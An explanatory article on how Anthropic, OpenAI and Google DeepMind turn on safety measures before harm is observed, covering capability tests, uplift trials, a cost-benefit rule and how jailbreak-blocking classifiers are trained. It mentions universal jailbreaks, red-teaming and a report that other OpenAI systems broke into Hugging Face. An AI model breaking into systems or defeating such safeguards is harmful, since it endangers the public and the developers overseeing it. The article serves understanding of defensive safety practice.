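# Why AI developers impose safeguards before any harm is observed

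## What does it mean to impose a safeguard before harm is observed?

AI safeguards are measures that keep people from using an AI model to cause harm or from stealing the model. Since 2025, several AI companies have turned on costly safeguards for models that had caused no known harm of the relevant kind and that no test had shown could cause it. The companies argue that safeguards take time to build, that nobody can recall a stolen or published model, that capability can rise sharply from one model to the next, and that proof of danger may come too late to be useful. Defenders of permissionless innovation, the view that society should allow new technology by default and deal with harms as they appear, reply that restrictions should wait until someone has shown harm.

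The best-documented cases come from three frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time: Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT series) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that links what a model can do in tests to the safeguards the company promises to have in place. These are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Such policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes its thresholds, the "Critical Capability Levels", as the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths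 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while other developers define it differently.

The three developers' thresholds for biological weapons are similar. Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's "High" level is meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm. Google DeepMind's "CBRN Uplift Level 1" is significant help that substantially increases the ability of an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties. Each threshold is defined by uplift, the extra success a person has at a task with AI help, so it depends on what that help is compared with. Anthropic compares it with the tools available in 2023, and Google DeepMind compares it with using no generative AI. A model can therefore cross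 either threshold without being more dangerous than rival products already on sale.

The promised safeguards fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards counter misuse through the model's normal interface: training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring, and extra access for vetted users. Security controls protect the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so a thief gets past every deployment safeguard. The developer of an open-weight model chooses to give every user this same ability by letting anyone download the weights.

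### Four states of evidence

"Before harm is observed" covers several situations, and the case for acting is not equally strong in all of them.

- Observed harm: someone has misused a model, or a model has acted on its own, and damage followed.
- Shown capability: no damage is known, but tests establish that the model can do the dangerous thing.
- Unresolved capability: the developer can no longer rule the ability out, and has not established it either.
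- Forecast capability: the current model falls short, and the developer expects a successor to get there.

OpenAI's assessments of its models' cyber capability went through three stages in ten months. In November 2025 the company judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but wrote in the system card (the safety document released with the model) that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". In February 2026 it could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. By September it believed it had shown that another model, GPT-6 Astra, met the next threshold, Critical.

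An activation is precautionary when a developer turns on the safeguards for a capability threshold before establishing that the model has crossed it. Most activations since 2025 have been precautionary, largely because of how the tests are designed. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) divides Anthropic's tests into two types. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test has a higher bar and is used to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is slow and hard to run because it usually requires a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. If a model does well on them, Anthropic can't use them to show that the model is below the threshold, but it also hasn't established that the model has crossed it.

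OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar arrangements. OpenAI uses "canary thresholds" in cybersecurity, which are scores a model must reach to count as High, though reaching them is not sufficient. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold to check whether a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level. An improving model will almost inevitably spend some time past the preliminary threshold before more demanding evaluation can settle whether it has the capability in question. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that this takes longer to determine as models come closer to a capability threshold.

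The rules also put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic explained when it announced the Opus 4 safeguards that its policy calls for the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. In the same announcement, Anthropic described the activation as something the policy *allows*, a choice to err on the side of caution. Both descriptions are accurate, but the word "precautionary" makes the decision sound more discretionary than it was. Once testing failed to show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, the policy as written left little room for releasing it under the old standard.

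### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ranks its protections by AI Safety Level, or ASL. Every Claude model before May 2025 ran under ASL-2, which included training to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and defences against opportunistic theft. Opus 4 was the first model the company released under ASL-3.

Anthropic decided to build the protections before it tested the model. It had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN threshold that ASL-2 protections were enough. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold or cross it. After that launch, it therefore resolved to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need, so that it would be prepared and could start refining the measures early. The test results for Opus 4 then left open whether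 the model needed the protections.

The test closest to the threshold's wording was a bioweapons planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through outside contractors, had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff of the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released alongside Opus 4) 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 63 per cent. Anthropic expresses uplift as the ratio of the assisted score to the control score:

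uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

By that measure, Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53× for Opus 4, 1.70× for Sonnet 4, and 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7 when regraded under the updated rubric. The company had decided that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5× or more would mean significant additional risk.

Opus 4 therefore fell within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out ASL-3. The data support that judgment. The groups were small, and Anthropic gave both the control score and the Opus 4 score a margin of 13 percentage points. A crude calculation using the extremes of those ranges gives ratios from about 1.3 to above 6, which includes both of Anthropic's thresholds for the ratio. The ratio could hardly have shown that Opus 4 exceeded the fivefold threshold, because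 even a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's 25 per cent. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Every participant, with or without Claude, ran into critical failures.

The other biology results were mixed. Two long virology tasks required the model to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treated scores below 50 per cent as ruling ASL-3 out and scores above 80 per cent as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one task and 72 per cent on the other. On a virology question set from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, it beat the expert average of 22.1 per cent, but so had Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic no longer considered the test informative. Opus 4 matched or exceeded human performance on three of four sets of laboratory questions and fell well short on the fourth, which involves reading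 figures.

The model did poorly on other tests. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27, and did slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. In another test, no Claude model managed to design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a pathogen and get past DNA suppliers' screening.

Outside testers seem to have strongly influenced the decision. Deloitte staff with long biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of making a weapon. They also reported critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some of Anthropic's external red-teamers, people hired to probe a model for dangerous behaviour, said that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously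 tested", as Anthropic put it. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but it comes from people who had worked with earlier models. Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model before release. Anthropic disclosed these tests but did not publish the results.

Sonnet 4 also scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, at 0.55 and 0.635, but Anthropic released it under ASL-2. Anthropic distinguished the two models by the whole pattern of results and by the red-teamers' judgement that Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker. It conceded that it did not know how uplift in a written exercise translates into real-world uplift, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge on paper. Shortly after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) discussed the same doubt about such tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of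 AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Despite its weaknesses, the planning trial went further than anything competitors had to show. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, compared seven of them in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and listed one such trial at Anthropic and none at the other six.

Anthropic protected Opus 4 with classifiers, separate language models that scan its inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous content, at first only content about biological weapons. The main target was the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a system's protections across many questions. Experts had told the company that an attacker would need help with a long series of steps, so a jailbreak that yields one forbidden fact matters much less. Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations,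 rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted organisations with legitimate work in the field.

Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people now had to approve any access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the secure systems. Because the weights are so large, the company hopes to notice a theft before the thief has copied the whole file. Anthropic called this control preliminary. It also said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

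### Biology at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision for different reasons. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and that a series of gains that each looked minor could bring a model to that level without any one release appearing to do so. This is a sensible guard against drift, but it has no natural stopping point, because the same reasoning applies equally to every later model that is slightly better than the last.

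The evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold was weaker than for Opus 4. The agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test. It was better than other models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median human expert. SecureBio found clearer gains on tasks that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The product apparently changed during SecureBio's testing, after which the agent gave short, quick answers and scored below o3 on two other question sets.

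OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent with its refusals removed. They saw large potential uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and the agent made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts were most reserved about uplift for novices, and OpenAI defines its threshold by what a novice could do.

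OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classed the reasoning version of the model as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeated the statement about definitive evidence almost word for word.

Google DeepMind's case falls between those two releases, on 1 August 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) confirms that the model reached the early-warning alert for CBRN Uplift Level 1, and that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the level itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model in the same family, had not reached any critical level. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with Deep Think and estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed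 without AI, but judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Its answers did not consistently get a user past every bottleneck.

Google DeepMind added measures to block dangerous answers, two layers of usage monitoring (automated flagging, then human review) and penalties for abusive accounts. It did not add a new level of security, since its framework called for the second of the security levels drawn up by RAND, a research organisation, and the company reported that it already met that level. Anthropic had raised its defences against theft and misuse together. The two companies responded differently to the same kind of finding about the same kind of weapon because their frameworks and existing safeguards differed.

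### Cybersecurity in 2026

The next activation concerned hacking. OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The company studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It assigned one benchmark to each skill.

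The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had significantly stronger cyber skills than its predecessors, but OpenAI still rated it below High capability because it lacked the necessary consistency. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three canary thresholds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company was not certain that the model had High capability but could not "rule out the possibility". On two of the three tests, the model did little or no better than GPT-5.2-Codex. It equalled its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles and scored 90 per cent against 87 on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.

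OpenAI acknowledged that these tests fall short of a real attack in several ways. The puzzles follow scripted paths, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The simulated networks in the third test, Cyber Range, have no defenders who might notice an intruder and are tidier than networks that people have used for years. The safeguards that went with the label included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. They also included automated monitors, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* guide for developers, that divert suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Vetted defenders could apply for fuller access.

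Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits the scheme less well. Limiting who may use a model is a drastic deployment safeguard, but this limit did not follow from a threshold as ASL-3 had for Opus 4. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the model's system card, identifies Mythos Preview as the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its policy, adopted in February 2026. That version puts less weight on yes-or-no verdicts about thresholds and more on an assessment of overall risk.

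The evidence changed fastest in the case of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability in the unreleased model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which explained the company's pauses in training, still referred to "preliminary evidence". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that, after further evaluations, the company believed Astra met the Critical threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step.

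OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the broad release two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company kept Astra's strongest cyber functions for a limited group and warned that the new protections might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Astra also only partly fits the phrase "before harm". In July 2026, other OpenAI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's account, that Astra was not involved. So when OpenAI restricted Astra, it had seen related harm from its other systems but none from Astra itself.

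| Date | Model | Threshold | Test evidence | Not known at the time | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, CBRN | Anthropic: 2.53× uplift in planning trial; 0.83 and 0.72 on virology tasks | Whether the model needed ASL-3 | Classifiers, monitoring, jailbreak rewards; over 100 security controls |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | OpenAI: gains on literature-heavy tasks; below median expert on protocols | Whether it could meaningfully help a novice | OpenAI's safeguards for High biological capability |
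| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Google DeepMind: alert threshold reached; experts saw uplift in some stages | Whether it had reached the critical level | Blocking of dangerous answers, monitoring, account penalties |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | High, biology and chemistry | OpenAI: no "definitive evidence", as with ChatGPT agent | Whether it could meaningfully help a novice | Same set as for ChatGPT agent |
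| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | OpenAI: passed all three canary thresholds | Whether the skills hold up against defended targets | Refusal training, monitors, rerouting, vetted access |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Less weight on yes-or-no thresholds | *Section 2*: overall risk assessment | What general access would have led to | Restricted release |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | OpenAI: internal tests and expert assessments, then further evaluations | On 7 August, whether it had crossed; OpenAI judged by 1 September that it had | Limited access to the strongest cyber tools; checks that can pause or stop tasks |

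### What became of the provisional labels

Astra's label went from provisional to confirmed in 25 days. The others have had slower and less tidy histories.

OpenAI came to treat its new models as High in biology by default. In February 2026 it was still "treating" its newest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, like the rest of the GPT-5 series. The evidence was of much the same kind as before. Tested without web browsing, GPT-5.3-Codex also fell short of the median expert on laboratory protocols. OpenAI's wording had changed slightly, however. It now said it was applying the same safeguards as for its other models that "reach this designation", whereas for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 it had claimed only that it was taking precautions.

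People were even quicker to treat the High label in cybersecurity as a finding. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported, alongside a company blog post that said OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. By August, Tarre described OpenAI's earlier systems simply as classified at the High threshold. A count of models that have "reached" a dangerous level can therefore mix models that the developer found to be at that level with models that it only failed to rule out.

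Google DeepMind left the biological question about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for further study. The model's cyber results suggest that an alert can persist from one model to the next without either reaching the level it warns of. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert for one of the cyber levels, and Deep Think set it off again, but the company judged that neither model had reached the level. Deep Think solved only 3 of the 13 hardest hacking challenges in one of the test suites.

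Anthropic had left open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2. When it updated the model to Claude Opus 4.1, it ran tests to rule out ASL-4 and some additional automated tests for ASL-3, which suggests that it was already turning its attention to the next threshold. The policy change of February 2026 then made the question of whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 less important. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 began its summary of the policy evaluations by stating that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release.

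## Why not wait for a harm and then respond?

Most technologies become safer because people release them, see what goes wrong and fix it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that most AI risks should be handled the same way, and calls the method "observe and mitigate". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.) A developer releases a system in stages of increasing scope and looks for trouble at each stage through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, which are payments to people who find faults. Once a risk has appeared, the developer adds stricter measures aimed at it. Some precautions can come earlier, but most progress on safety should come from this cycle.

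People who favour waiting argue that the effects of a new and fast-changing technology are hard to forecast, so early restrictions can backfire and reduce its benefits without reducing harm by as much. They cite airline deregulation, which studies found had large economic benefits and no adverse effect on safety. But when the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, it gave up control over fares and routes and kept its safety rules for aircraft and crews, so the example is good evidence about economic restrictions but weak evidence about safety precautions. The general case for learning from failure doesn't depend on airlines, though, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made it at length in his defence of trial and error.

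Shah and colleagues make an exception for severe harm, which they define as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash does not qualify, because ordinary cars crash fatally all the time, while the permanent destruction of humanity does. They leave the cases in between open, arguing that society should decide them rather than Google DeepMind.

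They call it obvious that "observe and mitigate" is insufficient for severe harm and argue it only briefly, but the car example suggests why. A single crash is a tragedy, but society can survive and investigate it, and engineers can learn from many crashes what to change. An engineered pandemic could be catastrophic the first time one is observed.

Their own example comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely find out by setting off a bomb, so they had to rule it out through theoretical analysis. The example shows that some questions need an answer before the first trial, but that answer may be harder to get for AI. The physicists could work from equations, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of whether a model will help someone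 start a pandemic, so they rely on tests of what the model can do.

Under the approach that Shah and colleagues describe, Google DeepMind forecasts when a model will cross a capability threshold and prepares mitigations in advance, but introduces them only if tests find the capability. The company therefore acts on evidence of a dangerous capability, without waiting for it to cause harm. It also defers work on risks that no foreseeable capability would create.

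### OpenAI's five criteria

A developer that makes an exception for severe harm has to say which risks qualify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria. The company closely tracks a capability, and prepares safeguards for it, if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas met all five in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research.

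A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm. This excludes disasters that cannot be connected to anything a model does, but not those that are merely unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three developers belong, surveyed practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The survey notes that a risk can be credible without being likely, but it also warns developers against becoming "overly speculative".

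OpenAI considers a risk measurable if it can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. Risks that may be real but that nobody can yet test properly go to a lower tier, the Research Categories, where OpenAI works on better tests and a clearer account of the danger. This tier includes self-replicating AI and nuclear weapons. OpenAI places nuclear weapons there because the necessary expertise is secret and it can't fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. Few harms could be larger than a nuclear explosion, so the size of a potential harm is not enough to put a risk on the main list.

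A risk counts as severe only if it could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or comparable economic damage. This leaves most everyday harms from AI to OpenAI's other policies. The company also moved persuasion out of the framework, a change that made the headline in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria", but did not specify which criterion they failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to respond too, but found the argument unconvincing because OpenAI's earlier framework had described a Critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act. It is hard to see why the risk from such a model would not be severe. It might fail the criteria for measurability or speed, but OpenAI did not argue this.

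An outcome is net new if nobody can currently bring it about as described without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline. The description includes the scale of the harm, its cost and who causes it. Some states can already make biological weapons, so a state laboratory making them would not be net new, but a novice making them would be. The criterion excludes harms that people can already cause just as easily with a search engine.

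The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable comes closest to Google DeepMind's distinction. A harm meets the requirement if people feel the damage as soon as the event occurs, or if they cannot avoid it because no feasible remedy exists. Waiting works best for the harms this excludes, which build up slowly and can be remedied.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has four criteria, nearly identical to OpenAI's. It doesn't separately require that a risk be measurable, but a risk counts as plausible only if Meta can simulate at least one threat scenario for it. Meta adds that harms that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied are still serious, and that it addresses them elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version of Meta's framework partly informed its own, so the similarity is weak evidence that the criteria are right.

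OpenAI writes in a footnote that past experience is an important source of information about existing risks, but that "net new" risks may require significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". If nobody can yet cause a certain kind of harm, there can be no record of anyone having caused it, so a company that waited for such a record would act too late to prevent the first case.

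The criteria for imposing safeguards may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### "Wait and see" in biology

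OpenAI applied this reasoning to biological weapons a month before it released ChatGPT agent. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company predicted that upcoming models would reach its High threshold. It described its approach as prevention and said it should not "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding what safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that its assessments of when a model reaches High rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and cannot definitively predict misuse in the real world. The need for laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. The company was investing in studies of how well novices do at harmless laboratory tasks with AI help, but began preparing safeguards without waiting for the results.

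OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on several models below the High threshold, including o3, before a model reached it. The company used the experience to improve its detection systems and fix problems in its human review, so it was using trial and error on the safeguards. If a filter on o3 missed something or blocked a harmless question, the mistake was unlikely to be disastrous, and OpenAI could correct it before a more dangerous model depended on the same filter. This is a good answer to the complaint that precaution prevents learning, at least for safeguards that a company can test on weaker models.

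The safeguards also made the models less useful to legitimate users. On sensitive topics such as virology and genetic engineering, OpenAI intended its models to give the general public high-level explanations and withhold the practical detail that a novice could misuse, so a student with an innocent question gets the same limited answer as a would-be attacker.

### A break-even rule

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A simple cost-benefit rule makes the comparison explicit. The figures below are illustrative, not any developer's estimates.

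Let p be the probability of the harm, H its size in money, e the share of it that a safeguard would prevent, and c the cost of the safeguard. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is p × H. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − e) × H, plus the cost c. The safeguard is worth having if the loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

p × e × H > c

The break-even probability, above which it makes sense to act, is therefore:

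p = c ÷ (e × H)

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent half of a harm worth $100 billion. If the harm occurred, the safeguard would avert $50 billion of it, a thousand times its cost, so it pays for itself if the chance of the harm, over the period the $50 million covers, is more than one in a thousand. A harm of $100 billion is at the lower end of what OpenAI calls severe. If each death counts as $10 million, roughly the value US government agencies use, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths.

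Someone who waits to see the harm before responding acts only when p reaches 100 per cent, which is a thousand times the break-even probability under these figures.

In this calculation, p must be the probability that the model adds. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 0.50 per cent without the model and 0.55 per cent with it. The model adds only 0.05 percentage points, which is below the break-even level of one in a thousand, even though the total chance of an attack is above it. This is why developers measure uplift, and why the Frontier Model Forum wants frameworks to concentrate on risks that a model increases beyond what existing tools allow.

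H should also include only damage that a later response could not repair. If a company could reverse 90 per cent of the harm afterwards at little cost, acting early would prevent only the remaining $10 billion of harm, and the break-even probability would rise to 1 per cent. If the harm were entirely reversible, acting early would gain nothing. Under this rule, as in Shah and colleagues, a company should wait if the damage is repairable and act early if it is large and permanent.

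| Illustrative case | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Safeguard costs $50 million and prevents half of a $100 billion harm | 0.1% |
| Same, but the harm is $10 billion | 1% |
| Same as the first case, but the harm is $1 trillion | 0.01% |
| Same as the first case, but the safeguard prevents only 5% of the harm | 1% |
| Same as the first case, but a later response could repair 90% of the harm | 1% |
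| Same as the first case, but the safeguard costs $5 billion | 10% |

### Can a large enough disaster justify anything?

The rule's obvious weakness is that a large enough H seems to justify any measure. If human extinction is assigned a cost of $1,000 trillion, the break-even probability for the same $50 million safeguard falls to one in ten million, which nobody can distinguish from no risk at all. If p were 0.1 per cent, the rule would justify spending up to $500 billion on a safeguard that halved the danger. A critic could make c enormous too, by imagining that the safeguard will delay a cure for a disease that kills millions. The calculation is useless if both sides can imagine whatever stakes they like.

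The value of p is also a guess. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from the failure rates of components. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and that when developers give numbers, these often come from experts rather than historical data. Experts may disagree about how likely an attack is to succeed without AI, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and without that figure developers can't calculate how much the model adds to the probability.

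OpenAI's "plausible" criterion partly deals with the first problem by excluding a disaster, even one of infinite size, if nobody can explain how a model would cause it. But an imaginative person can find a causal pathway to almost anything, and a pathway shows only that p is above zero. OpenAI also doesn't apply the criterion very strictly. It tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in capability could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That may well be a good reason to worry, but it is hard to trace a causal pathway to a consequence that is hard to predict. Meta's requirement of a scenario it can simulate is a better filter.

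The requirement that a risk be measurable is the stronger reply, because developers can then test whether a model needs the safeguard. A model that clearly cannot do the dangerous task does not need it, however severe the harm would be. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company had released those models even though a pandemic would have been no less severe at the time.

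The criterion excludes some dangers because they are hard to test, even though they may be likely. Tests also measure only what a model can do, whereas p depends too on whether anyone tries to use it for harm, has the necessary skill and materials, and gets away with it. The assumptions that OpenAI admitted are hard to test concern this step from a test score to an attack. Tests also tend to become inconclusive when a company needs them most. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its measurements showed that p might have gone up, but not by how much.

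The two criteria therefore address the worry about H better than the worry about p. They keep purely imaginary catastrophes out of the calculation and let weak models through, but they do not supply a probability. None of the five criteria weighs a safeguard's burden against its benefit. OpenAI promises that its internal safety group will try to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, but it sets no limit on how burdensome those measures can be.

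How much this matters depends on the safeguard. In the $50 million example, a company that believes p is about 1 per cent could be overestimating it by a factor of nearly ten and still be right to act. A narrow classifier for biological weapons may be a similar case. A halt to development could be harder to justify. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires one when a model reaches Critical capability in a tracked area, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If the halt cost $5 billion, the break-even probability for the same harm would be 10 per cent, and the company would need either much better evidence about p or a good reason to think H was far larger than $100 billion.

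## How long does a safeguard take to build?

If a model reaches a capability threshold before its safeguards exist, the developer must either halt, which is expensive, or release the model without protection. The developer can avoid this choice by starting work early enough to cover the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build a safeguard and having one that works.

Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 early to be ready before the protections were required and to start refining them sooner. To be ready, the company only needs to have built and tested the safeguards. Refining them may require using them on real customers, which is harder to justify when nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

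Anthropic also said in its announcement, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that turning on the higher standard early "simplifies model releases". Early protection therefore has a commercial advantage too, because a company that already applies the stricter safeguards can release a model without waiting to learn whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### The 87 days before Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 February 2025 and Opus 4 on 22 May, 87 days later. It decided to protect its next most advanced model only after releasing Sonnet 3.7, but had been working on the main safeguards for much longer.

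| Date | Step | Days before Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy lists the ASL-3 measures as in preparation | 611 |
| Late November 2024 at the latest | Two-month bounty on prototype classifiers begins | About 170 or more |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Public demonstration of the classifiers | 108 to 101 |
| 24 February 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 released under ASL-2 | 87 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the ASL-3 security standard | 8 |
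| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4 released under ASL-3 | 0 |

The bounty must have begun by late November 2024, because it lasted two months and the paper reporting its results came out in January 2025. The classifiers therefore took at least twice as long to develop as the time between the two models' releases. If Anthropic had started from nothing when it released Sonnet 3.7, it would probably have had to delay Opus 4 or release it without the classifiers.

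Anthropic (2023) predicted in the first version of its policy that the ASL-3 requirements might begin to apply in "the next year or two" and would take substantial effort to meet. They began to apply 20 months later. Those 20 months don't measure how quickly the company could have built the safeguards, because it had no fixed deadline for most of that time and some of the work was research into a method that might have failed.

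### How Constitutional Classifiers are made

The main safeguard against misuse of Opus 4 was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. To make them, Anthropic's researchers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In the example from the company's blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. Spelling out what is allowed helps keep the filters from blocking harmless questions.

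A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers in each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have another model invent new attacks. They use the results, along with ordinary harmless text, to train two more language models as filters.

The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates:

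p(complete answer is harmful | tokens so far)

The system stops the answer if the estimate goes above a set limit. It can't undo a stop, so the researchers gradually shift the training from the estimate at each token to the highest estimate so far.

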